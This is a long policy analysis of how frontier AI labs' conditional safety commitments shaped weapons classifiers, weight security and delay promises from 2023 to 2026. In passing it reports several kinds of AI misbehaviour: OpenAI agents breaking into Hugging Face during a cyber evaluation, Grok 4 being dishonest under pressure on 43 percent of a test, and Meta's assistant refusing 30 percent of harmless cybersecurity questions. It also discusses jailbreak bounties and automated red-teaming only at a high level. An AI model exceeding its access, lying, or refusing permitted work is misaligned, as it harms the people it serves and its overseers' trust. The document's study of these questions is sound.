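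The strength of the two companies' safeguards is harder to compare because no published test tried the same attacks on both. Anthropic released more evidence, including the results of its jailbreaking contests, though these mostly tested versions it did not deploy. OpenAI had fewer testers before launch and waited until launch to open a bounty for universal jailbreaks, by invitation and application. But it gave much more detail about finding and banning dangerous users, which classifiers alone do not do.

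The clearest difference is that outsiders could check Anthropic's commitment more easily than OpenAI's. Critics of Anthropic's security standard could hold the company to a written list of attackers. It is much harder to show that OpenAI has broken a promise to minimise risk sufficiently. This matters for the claim about lead time because a company that can always describe its existing safeguards as sufficient has less reason to fear being late.

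Even so, OpenAI started early and put a working monitor on models that did not require one. Its policy was looser than Anthropic's, so Anthropic would probably have built some kind of biology classifier under a looser policy too. The comparison doesn't show what either company would have done without a conditional commitment, because OpenAI had one as well. A company with none would be a better test.

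Google DeepMind's case provides little evidence on this question. In 2024 its framework did not attach protections to its capability levels, so a biology classifier would have satisfied it, and some other measure might have too. To tell whether the company was early, we would need to know when its Gemini models triggered early warnings, and what protections and level of security it had in place at those times.

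### Imitation, shared threat or shared commitment

Anthropic counts its rivals' frameworks among its policy's successes and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted theirs "within a few months". It also says that some companies have similar classifiers.

The claim about frameworks is plausible. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic's, though Google DeepMind took until 2024, which is longer than "a few months" suggests. But Anthropic was not the only influence on either company. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* points out that OpenAI's document is structured much like the outline published by ARC Evals, Anthropic's adviser, which had tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic. The British government had also asked leading developers about their scaling policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon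 and Inflection AI all published documents for the summit. Two companies that take advice from the same people and receive the same government request will produce similar policies even if neither copies the other.

Later evidence of borrowing is firmer. OpenAI said in 2025 that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled those in Anthropic's updated policy, and that Meta's framework had informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track.

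It is harder to show that anyone copied the classifiers. OpenAI could have read Anthropic's paper in January 2025, and both companies wrote down what to block before training classifiers to block it. But OpenAI linked its monitor to one it had built for images, and the designs differed. Anthropic's first classifiers checked everything in full, while OpenAI used a lightweight filter to decide what to check more closely. Anthropic adopted a similar two-stage design only later, so if one company borrowed the idea, it was more likely Anthropic. It is more likely still that both wanted to avoid running a compute-heavy monitor on millions of harmless conversations.

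The shared threat explains the timing better. Both companies' models were improving at the same kinds of biology questions in the first half of 2025, and both companies described the danger in almost the same terms, as models helping someone with basic training. Each launched under stronger protections without proof that its model was dangerous. A shared commitment probably explains why they didn't wait for proof, since both policies made the company responsible for having protections in place at a threshold it could not measure precisely. Fear of biological weapons alone would have been a reason to build monitors, but not necessarily to have them ready for a particular launch. OpenAI made the same choice for the reasoning version of GPT-5 in August 2025, when most of the safeguards already existed and the precaution was presumably much easier to take.

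Anthropic's account alone does not establish that Google DeepMind fits this pattern, because it does not name the companies whose classifiers Anthropic considered similar to its own.

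## What happened when the harder thresholds came near in 2026?

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI reached, or could not rule out having reached, thresholds whose protections they roughly knew how to build. The protections for the next thresholds were much harder. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that their models would cross those thresholds within two years, and that he knew of no plausible way to have the protections ready by then. By early September Anthropic had withdrawn its general promise to delay, and OpenAI had begun to release a model that it rated at the highest level of cyber risk in its framework.

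### Preparing for ASL-4

Anthropic set out the harder thresholds in March 2025. A model reaches CBRN-4 if it can substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also split its threshold for automated AI research in two. A model reaches AI R&D-4 when it can fully automate entry-level AI research, and AI R&D-5 when it can dramatically speed up effective scaling, the combined growth in computing power and training methods.

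Anthropic planned ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards for CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 but gave few details of either. Karnofsky says staff generally understood that they would have to protect the weights from state-backed hackers, whom ASL-3 does not cover, and perhaps stop them from jailbreaking the models. He thought Anthropic could do this in time only by pausing development, possibly for years, or by putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. He did not think either would be a good idea while other developers carried on.

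The teams working on ASL-3 had known what they were trying to finish. Karnofsky says that their urgency and focus had gone by the time they turned to ASL-4, because its goals were "daunting and abstract". They could try long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or they could improve security bit by bit and hope that the requirements would not apply soon, because AI progress slowed or governments imposed a pause. A heavier penalty doesn't help when a company expects to miss the deadline whatever it does.

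The penalty affected how people judged the models. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5, its policy would have required it to slow down or stop unilaterally. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the protections were on track, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls. His account is unflattering to his employer, but he gave it while defending the revision that removed the pressure.

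Anthropic's earlier publications support part of his account. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 before training its first ASL-3 model, which should have forced it to think a level ahead. On 31 March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level by the time it developed models at the level below. Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3, came out less than eight weeks later. Anthropic explained that its thresholds did not fall naturally into discrete levels, and promised instead to reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Its point about the thresholds is fair, but it still described its higher levels as "largely undefined" in February 2026, so outsiders could not have identified what it was late in doing.

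Karnofsky concluded that a forcing function works best when its target is ambitious but achievable. Robustness to jailbreaks on weapons questions was such a target. The ASL-3 security standard was either easy or out of reach, depending on how people read it, and the ASL-4 goals were far from achievable. Anthropic had set all of them by asking what would make the risk low, not what a company could manage. He compared this to a runner in a five-kilometre race, who will run faster trying to beat a personal record than the world record.

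He also said he had gone along with the old approach because he assumed that companies would push back on anything impossible, and that some goals that looked impossible might turn out not to be. Even when a goal was impossible, he thought it useful to agree that it was desirable, begin work, and "figure something out" later. He had not expected people to treat the policies as hard promises that were very difficult to revise.

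The trouble with Karnofsky's rule is that people often learn what is achievable only by trying. Jailbreaks were an unsolved problem in 2023, so a company that chose only targets it felt able to hit might have left out the jailbreak target, which he now counts as the policy's main success. He half concedes this by writing that the goal was achievable, "at least, it turned out". The company also decides for itself what it can achieve, and it has an interest in choosing easy targets. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, read the same record and complained that Anthropic had simply not been proactive enough about ASL-4.

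### The zone of ambiguity

A conditional commitment takes effect only when someone decides that a model has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic found this harder to decide than it had expected. It called the problem a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and by the time such a study ends, the company has more powerful models than the one tested.

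Karnofsky thinks a developer may spend a long time between these two points. When he helped design the policies, he imagined a single line that a model would cross early enough for companies to act before imposing serious risk, but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments. He now thinks that was a mistake. He expects that a company that paused as soon as it could no longer prove its model safe would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and that its rivals would raise money and recruit staff more easily.

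The effect of this uncertainty on a company's decision depends on how hard the safeguards are to put in place. When Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, its classifiers were nearly finished, and the safest course was to switch them on. ASL-4 safeguards did not exist, so the same uncertainty gave the company a reason to conclude that the threshold was still some way off. The uncertainty therefore probably brought the ASL-3 safeguards forward but not the ASL-4 ones.

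Anthropic handled the doubt differently for AI R&D-4. On 10 February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to write an affirmative case identifying the main dangers from a model pursuing its own aims and explaining how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised one for every later frontier model clearly more capable than that one. That condition is much easier to judge than whether a model can replace a junior researcher, and it led to a report on time, though the report was an analysis and not a safeguard.

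Since then Anthropic has revised its main research threshold twice, in April and in July. Under the current wording, a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Progress at double speed would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

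In July Anthropic added that a constant rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. It reasoned that the trend would then probably continue rather than accelerate. But under this definition AI could do a large share of the research without crossing the threshold, as long as progress from other sources had slowed by as much as AI added. The company admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

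### What replaced the promise to delay

As late as 2025, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless adequate safeguards were in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer made that commitment.

Anthropic gave three reasons. The ambiguity weakened its public case that the danger was real. Politicians had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, so regulation was not arriving as Anthropic had hoped. And it thought one company might be unable to build the higher-level protections alone. If a careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic noted that this had not yet happened. It also said it could have kept the old structure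 by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 in a way that made compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of its industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In the current version, the plans and the recommendations differ most at the highest levels.

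| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams gain no significant help, through use or theft |
| Standing in for the rare experts needed to make novel ones | Extend the ASL-3 protections to more uses, and advise governments on detection | The same argument for well-resourced teams, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
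| Automating the research of large, top-tier teams | Carry out most of the goals on its safety roadmap | Protection against users backed by top-tier states, and against insiders up to the chief executive |

Anthropic retained its promise to delay in two narrow situations. If it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are as good. If a single rival adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to do so, but not to delay.

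Neither promise to delay would apply unless rivals fell well behind or all became demonstrably careful. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition has been met. Karnofsky thought the benefits and drawbacks of these clauses were both "pretty low", and described the clauses as signalling intentions.

The company must also report more often, publishing a Risk Report every three to six months whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. If it judges that the industry is creating high risk, and wants to go ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must describe how its protections compare with its rivals' and what it has done to press for regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, as well as the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

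Most of these duties are due on set dates, which avoids having to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. But if a dangerous model arrives sooner, the protections do not become due any sooner.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where people discuss AI risks, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some told him they were aiming to withstand state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they could not. He had asked because he thought Anthropic had already gone back on an earlier understanding that it would not advance the state of the art. He says employees contrasted that vague understanding with the policy's explicit commitments. He thinks a promise is not a commitment if a company can rewrite it whenever it prefers not to keep it. He exempted Karnofsky, whose comments to him had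 been consistent over time.

Mowshowitz made a similar charge but was glad that Anthropic had announced the change before it needed it. He pointed out that the previous policy had let Anthropic lower its safeguards only if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Under the new policy, Anthropic can be the first to do so. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a detailed reading of the new text, he concluded that the policy had "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". He thought the parts that still mattered were the Risk Reports, the published goals, and the points at which senior people or the Trust could block a decision. He also worried that, without the prospect of having to stop, the company would invest too little in precautions.

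Karnofsky replied that the policy had always allowed for revision, including when rivals did not adopt similar protections. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for making the commitment seem firmer than that, and wished the first version had not done so. He also rejected the idea that the company could revise its policy whenever it liked, since this revision had taken him a year. He thought it would have been worse to keep the old text until Anthropic had to invoke the escape clause, because other companies would have learned that such promises are dropped as soon as they become inconvenient and that nobody objects.

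Habryka and Karnofsky disagree less about the policy than about the breach. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" given what Anthropic was trying to do and thought it right to abandon it, but said that people should still hold a company to account for breaking its word. If outsiders respond to a broken promise by asking only whether the new policy is sensible, as Karnofsky would like, companies will face very little penalty for breaking the next one, and so will have little reason to start work on safeguards early.

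Karnofsky believes that the old promise got most of its force from a publicly declared goal that leaders backed, and only a little from the threat of a pause. But if Habryka's dozen conversations are representative, many employees believed the threat. That doesn't show that it made anyone work faster, and people defending their employer to a critic may overstate how strict its rules are. Still, staff who expected a pause had a reason to finish the safeguards, and staff under version 3.0 no longer have that reason.

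### The Roadmap's first eight months

Removing the threat set up a rough test of Karnofsky's view. Anthropic replaced the old requirements with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. It calls them "public goals" rather than hard commitments, and it grades its own progress. It says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it could not meet it. Anthropic (2026) lists each change, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the original wording, so readers can compare the old and new goals.

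| Goal on the first Roadmap | Target date | State on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met, with two follow-on projects "broadly achieved" |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March, with no further goal |
| Propose policies to governments | 1 July 2026 | Logged as met on 8 July |
| Check more systematically that Claude follows its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
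| Build automated red-teaming that beats the bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October |
| Investigate attacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Record and monitor all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Improve security across the board | 1 July 2027 | Open, and widened in October |

The red-teaming goal is the most informative because Anthropic was only moderately confident of reaching it and called it a research problem. The company ran an automated system against three generations of its classifiers, using the eight questions from its April to September bug bounties, which paid outsiders for successful attacks. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and equalled it in the other. It took one to two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

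Anthropic finished twelve weeks early, which is consistent with the idea that a public goal can drive work without a threat. But it reported a test only on biological weapons, although the original goal also covered chemical weapons, and it has not yet published the fuller account it promised. Progress in AI may also explain much of the speed, since an automated attacker improves as the models behind it do. Having a method for finding holes in a classifier also does not mean that the classifier is free of them.

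Only the security projects remain from the preparation for state-level attackers. In one, Anthropic was to work out how it would do research under extreme security, with isolated networks and strict physical controls. It planned to finish an inventory of the necessary components, with cost estimates, by 15 May. On 5 May it moved the date to 30 September so that the same people could work on general security, and said it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had the inventory and prototype environments for measuring how much the restrictions slowed people down, and had begun using some of the controls. It had done little on physical security. It now planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future".

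The other project guards against an attacker who secretly alters a model. Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights, and began signing all its internal traffic in tokens, the units of text that its models process. The signatures have already exposed one rare, harmless fault. These are early results, and neither project would stop a determined state from stealing the weights today. But Karnofsky had described ASL-4 preparation as a choice between long shots and drifting, and within eight months of the change the company had projects with dates attached and some results from them. This is the best evidence for his view that a modest target can produce more work than an impossible one.

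Anthropic's handling of two other goals weakens the case for public targets. It had planned to follow its report on data retention with a new goal, but decided against it even though it was starting a major project on the subject. It explained that "other internal processes will provide adequate forcing functions", so it thinks some safety work needs no public promise.

Anthropic dropped its goal on Claude's constitution about two and a half weeks after the target date. The constitution describes the character and principles Anthropic wants the model to have, and is unrelated to the list behind the company's classifiers. Anthropic had kept the document up to date and used interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, in its assessments. But it had tested those assessments against deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it intended. It also stopped routinely checking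 samples of its training data against the constitution, because the checks found nothing that other reviews had missed. That may well be a good reason to stop, but when a company sets, grades and retires its own goal, an outsider cannot easily tell a sensible change of mind from a failure to meet it.

We can learn little from several of the early successes. Anthropic was "highly confident" from the start that it would choose its security projects and write its report on data retention by April, and both were first steps. The dates also don't depend on what models can do. Anthropic thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and expects to have reached most of its goals by then. But its deadline for the broad improvement in security, which would help protect the weights of such a model, is July 2027. Under the old policy, a model that arrived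 before its safeguards would have had to wait for them.

Anthropic has therefore kept working at a reasonable pace on goals it chose because it could reach them. There is no sign so far of the collapse Anthropic's harshest critics expected, but eight months is a short time, and new laws and public attention may have kept the work going. It is also hard to compare this progress fairly with the old commitments, because nobody wrote a dated plan for ASL-4.

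### OpenAI's Critical model

OpenAI retained its promise to delay, and in August 2026 it had to act on it. Its April 2025 framework described the protections a "High" model would need. Models at the level above, "Critical", also needed safeguards during development, but OpenAI had not worked out what these should be, so it said it would halt further development until it had specified them.

Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that on 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI also paused internal work on the model that did not meet strengthened controls. The company wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also paused some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward, for two weeks and delayed its largest planned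 run of this kind until 28 August. On 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. Two days later OpenAI began a wider release of a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

The framework let OpenAI wait until the ability arrived before deciding what would make it safe, and the dates suggest that it largely did so. OpenAI first placed a model at High in cybersecurity in February, so it had about six months' warning that Critical might follow. It then took 25 days to move from its first public doubt about Astra to a designation with new limits on access. OpenAI may have been preparing some of the controls for much longer, and it could build on the monitors and the programme for vetted users that it had started at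 High. But it stopped work while it strengthened its safeguards, which it would not have needed to do if it had finished and tested the Critical safeguards in advance.

A promise to halt until the safeguards are specified can stop a company from going ahead without protections, and in this case it may have done so for a few weeks. But it doesn't give anyone a target to plan towards, which is how conditional commitments are supposed to bring work forward. It is also uncertain whether the promise caused the delay. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation, which would have given OpenAI strong reasons to stop and tighten its controls under any policy.

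Even so, the episode counts against one of Karnofsky's arguments. He wrote in February that no frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Two weeks of limited training is perhaps not significant, but it does show that a leading company can stop some of its most valuable work without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

### How Anthropic limited its Mythos models

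Anthropic had already held back a model because of its cyber abilities, though it had not promised to do so. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and decided not to release it to the public. It gave access to organisations that maintain important software, provided they used the model for cybersecurity, so that they could find and fix weaknesses before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, the document that accompanies a launch, that the decision was due largely to Mythos's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws and did not stem from the requirements of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

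Version 3 of the policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. On 2 April, a few days before the announcement, Anthropic added a clarification that it remained free to pause development, or take similar steps, even when the policy did not require it. Anthropic therefore restricted access to the model on its own judgement, which the policy allowed but did not prompt. Restricting access also differs from building a safeguard early. Anthropic kept the model from most customers because it did not yet have the protections to make a general release safe, and a commitment covering cyberattacks might have led it to start on those protections sooner.

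The policy did apply to biological weapons, and Anthropic changed the threshold shortly before having to use it. In a copy of the Roadmap from May, Anthropic (2026) described the next level of danger as the point where a model could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. On 26 May it revised the threshold in its policy "to better track the threat model of concern". The threshold now requires that a model can substitute for one of the few hundred or so leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit, and that the weapon can cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

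Two weeks later, in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet judged that it had not crossed the threshold. Under the older description, it would have been much less clear whether it had. The new test may be better, since it focuses on the skill that is the real barrier to making such weapons, and a model can help significantly without being able to replace an expert.

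Karnofsky had predicted that honest assessments would become easier once crossing a threshold no longer meant a pause. Crossing this one would only have obliged Anthropic to extend its existing protections to more uses and advise governments on detecting the threat. The company therefore had little reason to deny crossing it, which makes its answer somewhat more believable than it would have been a year earlier.

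## Would the protections have been built anyway?

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its cyber abilities, although no commitment required it to. Companies evidently have other reasons to guard their models, and might have built the classifier guards and security controls of 2025 for those reasons too. The possible reasons are earlier pledges to the US government, the commercial value of model weights, pressure from customers, courts and government testers, new laws, and staff who would have worried about the risk under any policy.

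Companies have a stronger commercial motive to secure a model's weights than to filter weapons questions. A company that sells access to a model loses business if a rival steals the weights, whereas a filter costs money to run and turns away paying scientists.

### The pledges that came first

In July 2023, two months before Anthropic's first policy took effect, seven companies made voluntary promises to the White House. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from a privacy advocacy group, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), includes a promise to limit access to model weights to people whose jobs required it, set up a programme to detect insider threats, and store and use the weights in a suitably secure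 environment. On 12 September, a week before Anthropic's policy took effect, eight more companies made the same promise, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

Weight security therefore did not begin with conditional commitments. When Anthropic announced its policy, it said that its ASL-2 measures overlapped significantly with its White House commitments. The policy added a higher standard for later models and a penalty for missing it. The companies that signed the White House pledge did not say which attackers their security had to withstand, and nothing would happen to a model if the security fell short. They also promised to protect only unreleased weights, so Meta, which had just published the weights of its Llama 2 model, could sign and continue publishing weights.

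The companies promised to test whether their models made it easier to make or use weapons, and to report their safety evaluations, but they did not promise to block anything. A worrying test result gives a company a reason to build a filter but no deadline for finishing it. The pledge is therefore a good rival explanation for basic weight security but a poor one for the classifiers.

It is also a public promise. If it led companies to restrict access to their weights, this would suggest that an unconditional promise can have some of the same effect, and would not show that companies act without promises.

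### What stolen weights cost their owners

In the White House text, the companies agreed to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property for their business" and to protect them like their most valuable trade secrets. They had recent reason to, because in March 2023 someone had posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online, within days of Meta starting to share them with selected researchers. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a compressed copy of one of Mistral's models.

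A rival can also copy a model without stealing it, by training another model on large numbers of its answers, which is called distillation. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, wrote in its August 2025 framework that it had defences against this (xAI, 2025). It was especially concerned about people extracting the model's reasoning traces, the steps it writes out before answering, because a competitor could use them to reproduce advanced abilities with far less computing power. No capability threshold called for these defences, and they protect xAI's business at least as directly as they protect the public.

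In the same framework, xAI claimed that its security was good enough to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. This is roughly the attacker that ASL-3 is meant to stop, and Anthropic had activated ASL-3 three months earlier. xAI had no threshold that required stronger security, so if its claim was true, a company without a conditional commitment on weight security had reached about the same level at about the same time.

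But the claim was a single sentence, and unlike Anthropic, xAI did not describe the controls behind it. xAI (2026) later said that it encrypted its weights, followed NIST 800-171 (a US government standard for contractors that handle sensitive information), and underwent evaluations under SOC 2 (a common auditing standard). A company that sells to businesses and governments would want most of these measures anyway.

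The commercial motive also has a limit, because a company counts only its own losses. Suppose a security control costs 10 a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 5 to 3 percent. If a theft would cost the company 400, the control saves it 0.02 × 400 = 8 a year, so the company would not buy it. If the thief could also use the model to do 300 of damage to other people, the control would save 0.02 × 700 = 14 in all, which is more than it costs. A commitment can make the company buy it. The company's loss is also smaller than the value of the weights might suggest, because the company keeps its own copy and newer models soon replace the stolen one.

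In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta promises to restrict access to the weights of its most dangerous models "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Strangely, it attached no such qualification to the risk level below.

Some developers give their weights away instead of protecting them. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, Mistral publishes those of some models, and Meta did so with its Llama models. Whether a company guards its weights depends first on whether it makes money by keeping them private. This explains the largest difference between developers better than their safety policies do.

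### Customers, courts and government testers

Buyers care about safeguards. When Microsoft offered xAI's Grok 4 to its cloud customers, it told them in *Grok 4* (2025) to add their own safety instructions and run Microsoft's content filter. The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop reported that the security firm SplxAI had tested Grok 4 and found it much safer with even basic protective instructions. SplxAI in effect advised business customers to provide their own security.

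Business customers want a model that does not embarrass them or leak their data, and they can buy or write much of that protection themselves. They have little reason to demand that a model refuse questions about virology. The customers who ask such questions are mostly scientists, and refusals get in their way.

Fear of lawsuits gives companies more reason to build a weapons filter. Wildeford cites a tort law paper for the argument that a developer could be liable if it fails to take reasonable precautions against malicious use. Since courts look at what similar companies do, this pressure grows as more companies install filters. In 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI were working on theirs, courts had no industry practice to refer to. Liability therefore explains the later filters better than the first ones, and the later companies may have faced this pressure only because the first had acted.

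Government experts have mostly helped companies decide what to block and find what the filters missed. xAI drew up its list of forbidden topics with SecureBio, RAND, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium and NIST, the US standards agency. The UK AI Security Institute found holes in ChatGPT agent that OpenAI then patched. Neither agency could hold back a launch, and OpenAI had already built the safeguards that the British testers attacked. Their work probably improved the filters, but there is little sign that it prompted companies to build them.

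### What the laws changed

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and in July 2025 it published a Code of Practice that shows developers of the most capable models how to comply. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows a year later. OpenAI had a weapons monitor in public use by April 2025, and Anthropic had its classifiers running by May. If the laws caused these safeguards, it was because the companies anticipated the laws. That is possible for the European rules, which were public in draft from late 2024, but Anthropic had described its classifier research months before that.

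The laws had a clear effect on what companies publish. xAI (2025) dated a new version of its framework 31 December, the day before SB 53 took effect. In the version of 30 June 2026, xAI credits the European Code for its terminology and for how it identified its main risks. xAI now lists harmful manipulation as a separate risk, which it had not done in August 2025. It also promises to keep a written security goal that sets out which attackers it must stop, including insiders and state-sponsored groups.

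The new version is weaker in another respect. In August 2025, xAI promised to release a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. The June 2026 section on these weapons has no such figure. Instead, xAI says it will go ahead only if it determines that the risks are acceptable.

Anthropic describes all three sets of rules as requirements to create and publish frameworks, which a company can meet without building a better filter. Mistral, the leading European developer, came last among nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), even though it faces the strictest rules at home.

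### xAI builds a filter after the launch

xAI had promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework, and it released a draft in February 2025. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework Draft* (2025), classifiers appeared among the measures that it "may potentially utilize" against weapons misuse. The company left the thresholds for malicious use to a later version. It did say that it intended to have adequate safeguards in Grok before general release.

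xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a safety report, according to Fortune (2025). An outside tester who tried the model on 10 and 11 July reported finding no effective protection (*xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails*, 2025). Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, said that Google and OpenAI had problems too but at least did something to assess safety before deployment, according to Futurism. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that it was false to say the company had run no tests for dangerous abilities.

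On 15 July the tester noticed that xAI had added simple keyword filters, apparently for chemical, biological and self-harm topics. They stopped none of the attacks in the post. By 20 August, xAI had deployed model-based filters across all its products. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives the model's strong biological abilities as the reason. Human experts average 22 percent on one virology test. On its text questions, Grok 4 had scored 60 percent through xAI's API and 71 percent on its website.

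xAI's filters look for five kinds of help: planning a weapon, getting around controls on supplies, obtaining the materials, understanding how to alter a pathogen's traits, and carrying out the laboratory methods. The design resembles those of Anthropic and OpenAI, which also began with a written list.

xAI is the closest example in the record of a company building weapons filters without a firm commitment. Someone who thinks the protections would have come anyway can point out that xAI took six days to install a crude filter and six weeks to document a better one, although its policy required neither. But Anthropic and OpenAI had their safeguards running on launch day, while xAI released a model with expert-level virology knowledge and responded to criticism afterwards. A firm rule would at least have required xAI to decide before the launch whether its protections were good enough.

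xAI also had help that the first companies lacked. Anthropic's researchers had published their method in January 2025, and critics could shame xAI by pointing to what its rivals did. If the rivals' commitments had produced those examples, xAI's filter is partly a result of them as well.

How well the filters work is uncertain. The review *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* finds that OpenAI and especially Anthropic published decent evidence, Google DeepMind said almost nothing about how its classifiers work, and xAI never explained what its "filters" were or how good they were. The review calls xAI's claims dubious. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the company's filter refused almost all direct requests for restricted knowledge, but direct requests are the easy case, since someone determined to get the information would try to disguise the request.

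xAI's numerical limits also did not commit it to much. The only other one in its August 2025 framework allowed a model to be dishonest on up to half of the questions in a test of lying under pressure. Grok 4's rate was 43 percent.

### Meta tightens its policy and its product together

Meta published its first frontier safety framework in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. It had already released Llama Guard, a classifier that developers could run alongside its downloadable models, and by 2024 the classifier's categories included weapons of mass destruction. Meta had therefore built a weapons filter before it had any frontier safety policy. But anyone who downloaded a model could leave the filter off, so it could not stop a person who wanted to misuse the model.

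In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark as the model behind its own assistant, without publishing the weights. Meta also replaced its first framework with what it called a significantly more rigorous one. Under the new framework, if a model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, Meta may deploy it only after adding safeguards and checking that they reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

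Meta reported in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* that it could not rule out such a contribution in chemistry and biology. Its experts had devised tasks that would otherwise hold an attacker back. A version of the model without its usual safety training gave possibly useful answers on 10 of 15 chemical tasks and about half of 16 biological ones. Meta then released the model with what it described as filtered training data, safety training and system-level guardrails, and monitored users' behaviour over time. It had already switched on the chemical and biological protections when it tried early versions on a small share of users.

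Meta tested refusals with 501 prompts written by SecureBio. Its assistant refused 98 percent of the harmful ones, compared with 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, 75 percent for GPT-5.4 and 62 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison favors Meta somewhat, because it tested its finished product against the models its rivals sell to developers, which lack the extra safeguards that the rivals' own apps may have. The 98 percent rate is still high, but Meta's fast assistant was also over-cautious, refusing 30 percent of harmless questions about cybersecurity, compared with 11 percent for the underlying model.

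Meta followed the order that proponents of conditional commitments hoped for. It wrote the rule, tested the model, added the protections and then released the model. Three months later, Meta reported in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) that it could no longer rule out high risk in cybersecurity either, and it again added safeguards before release. It had already installed a monitor for cyber misuse in April, when its own assessment did not require one.

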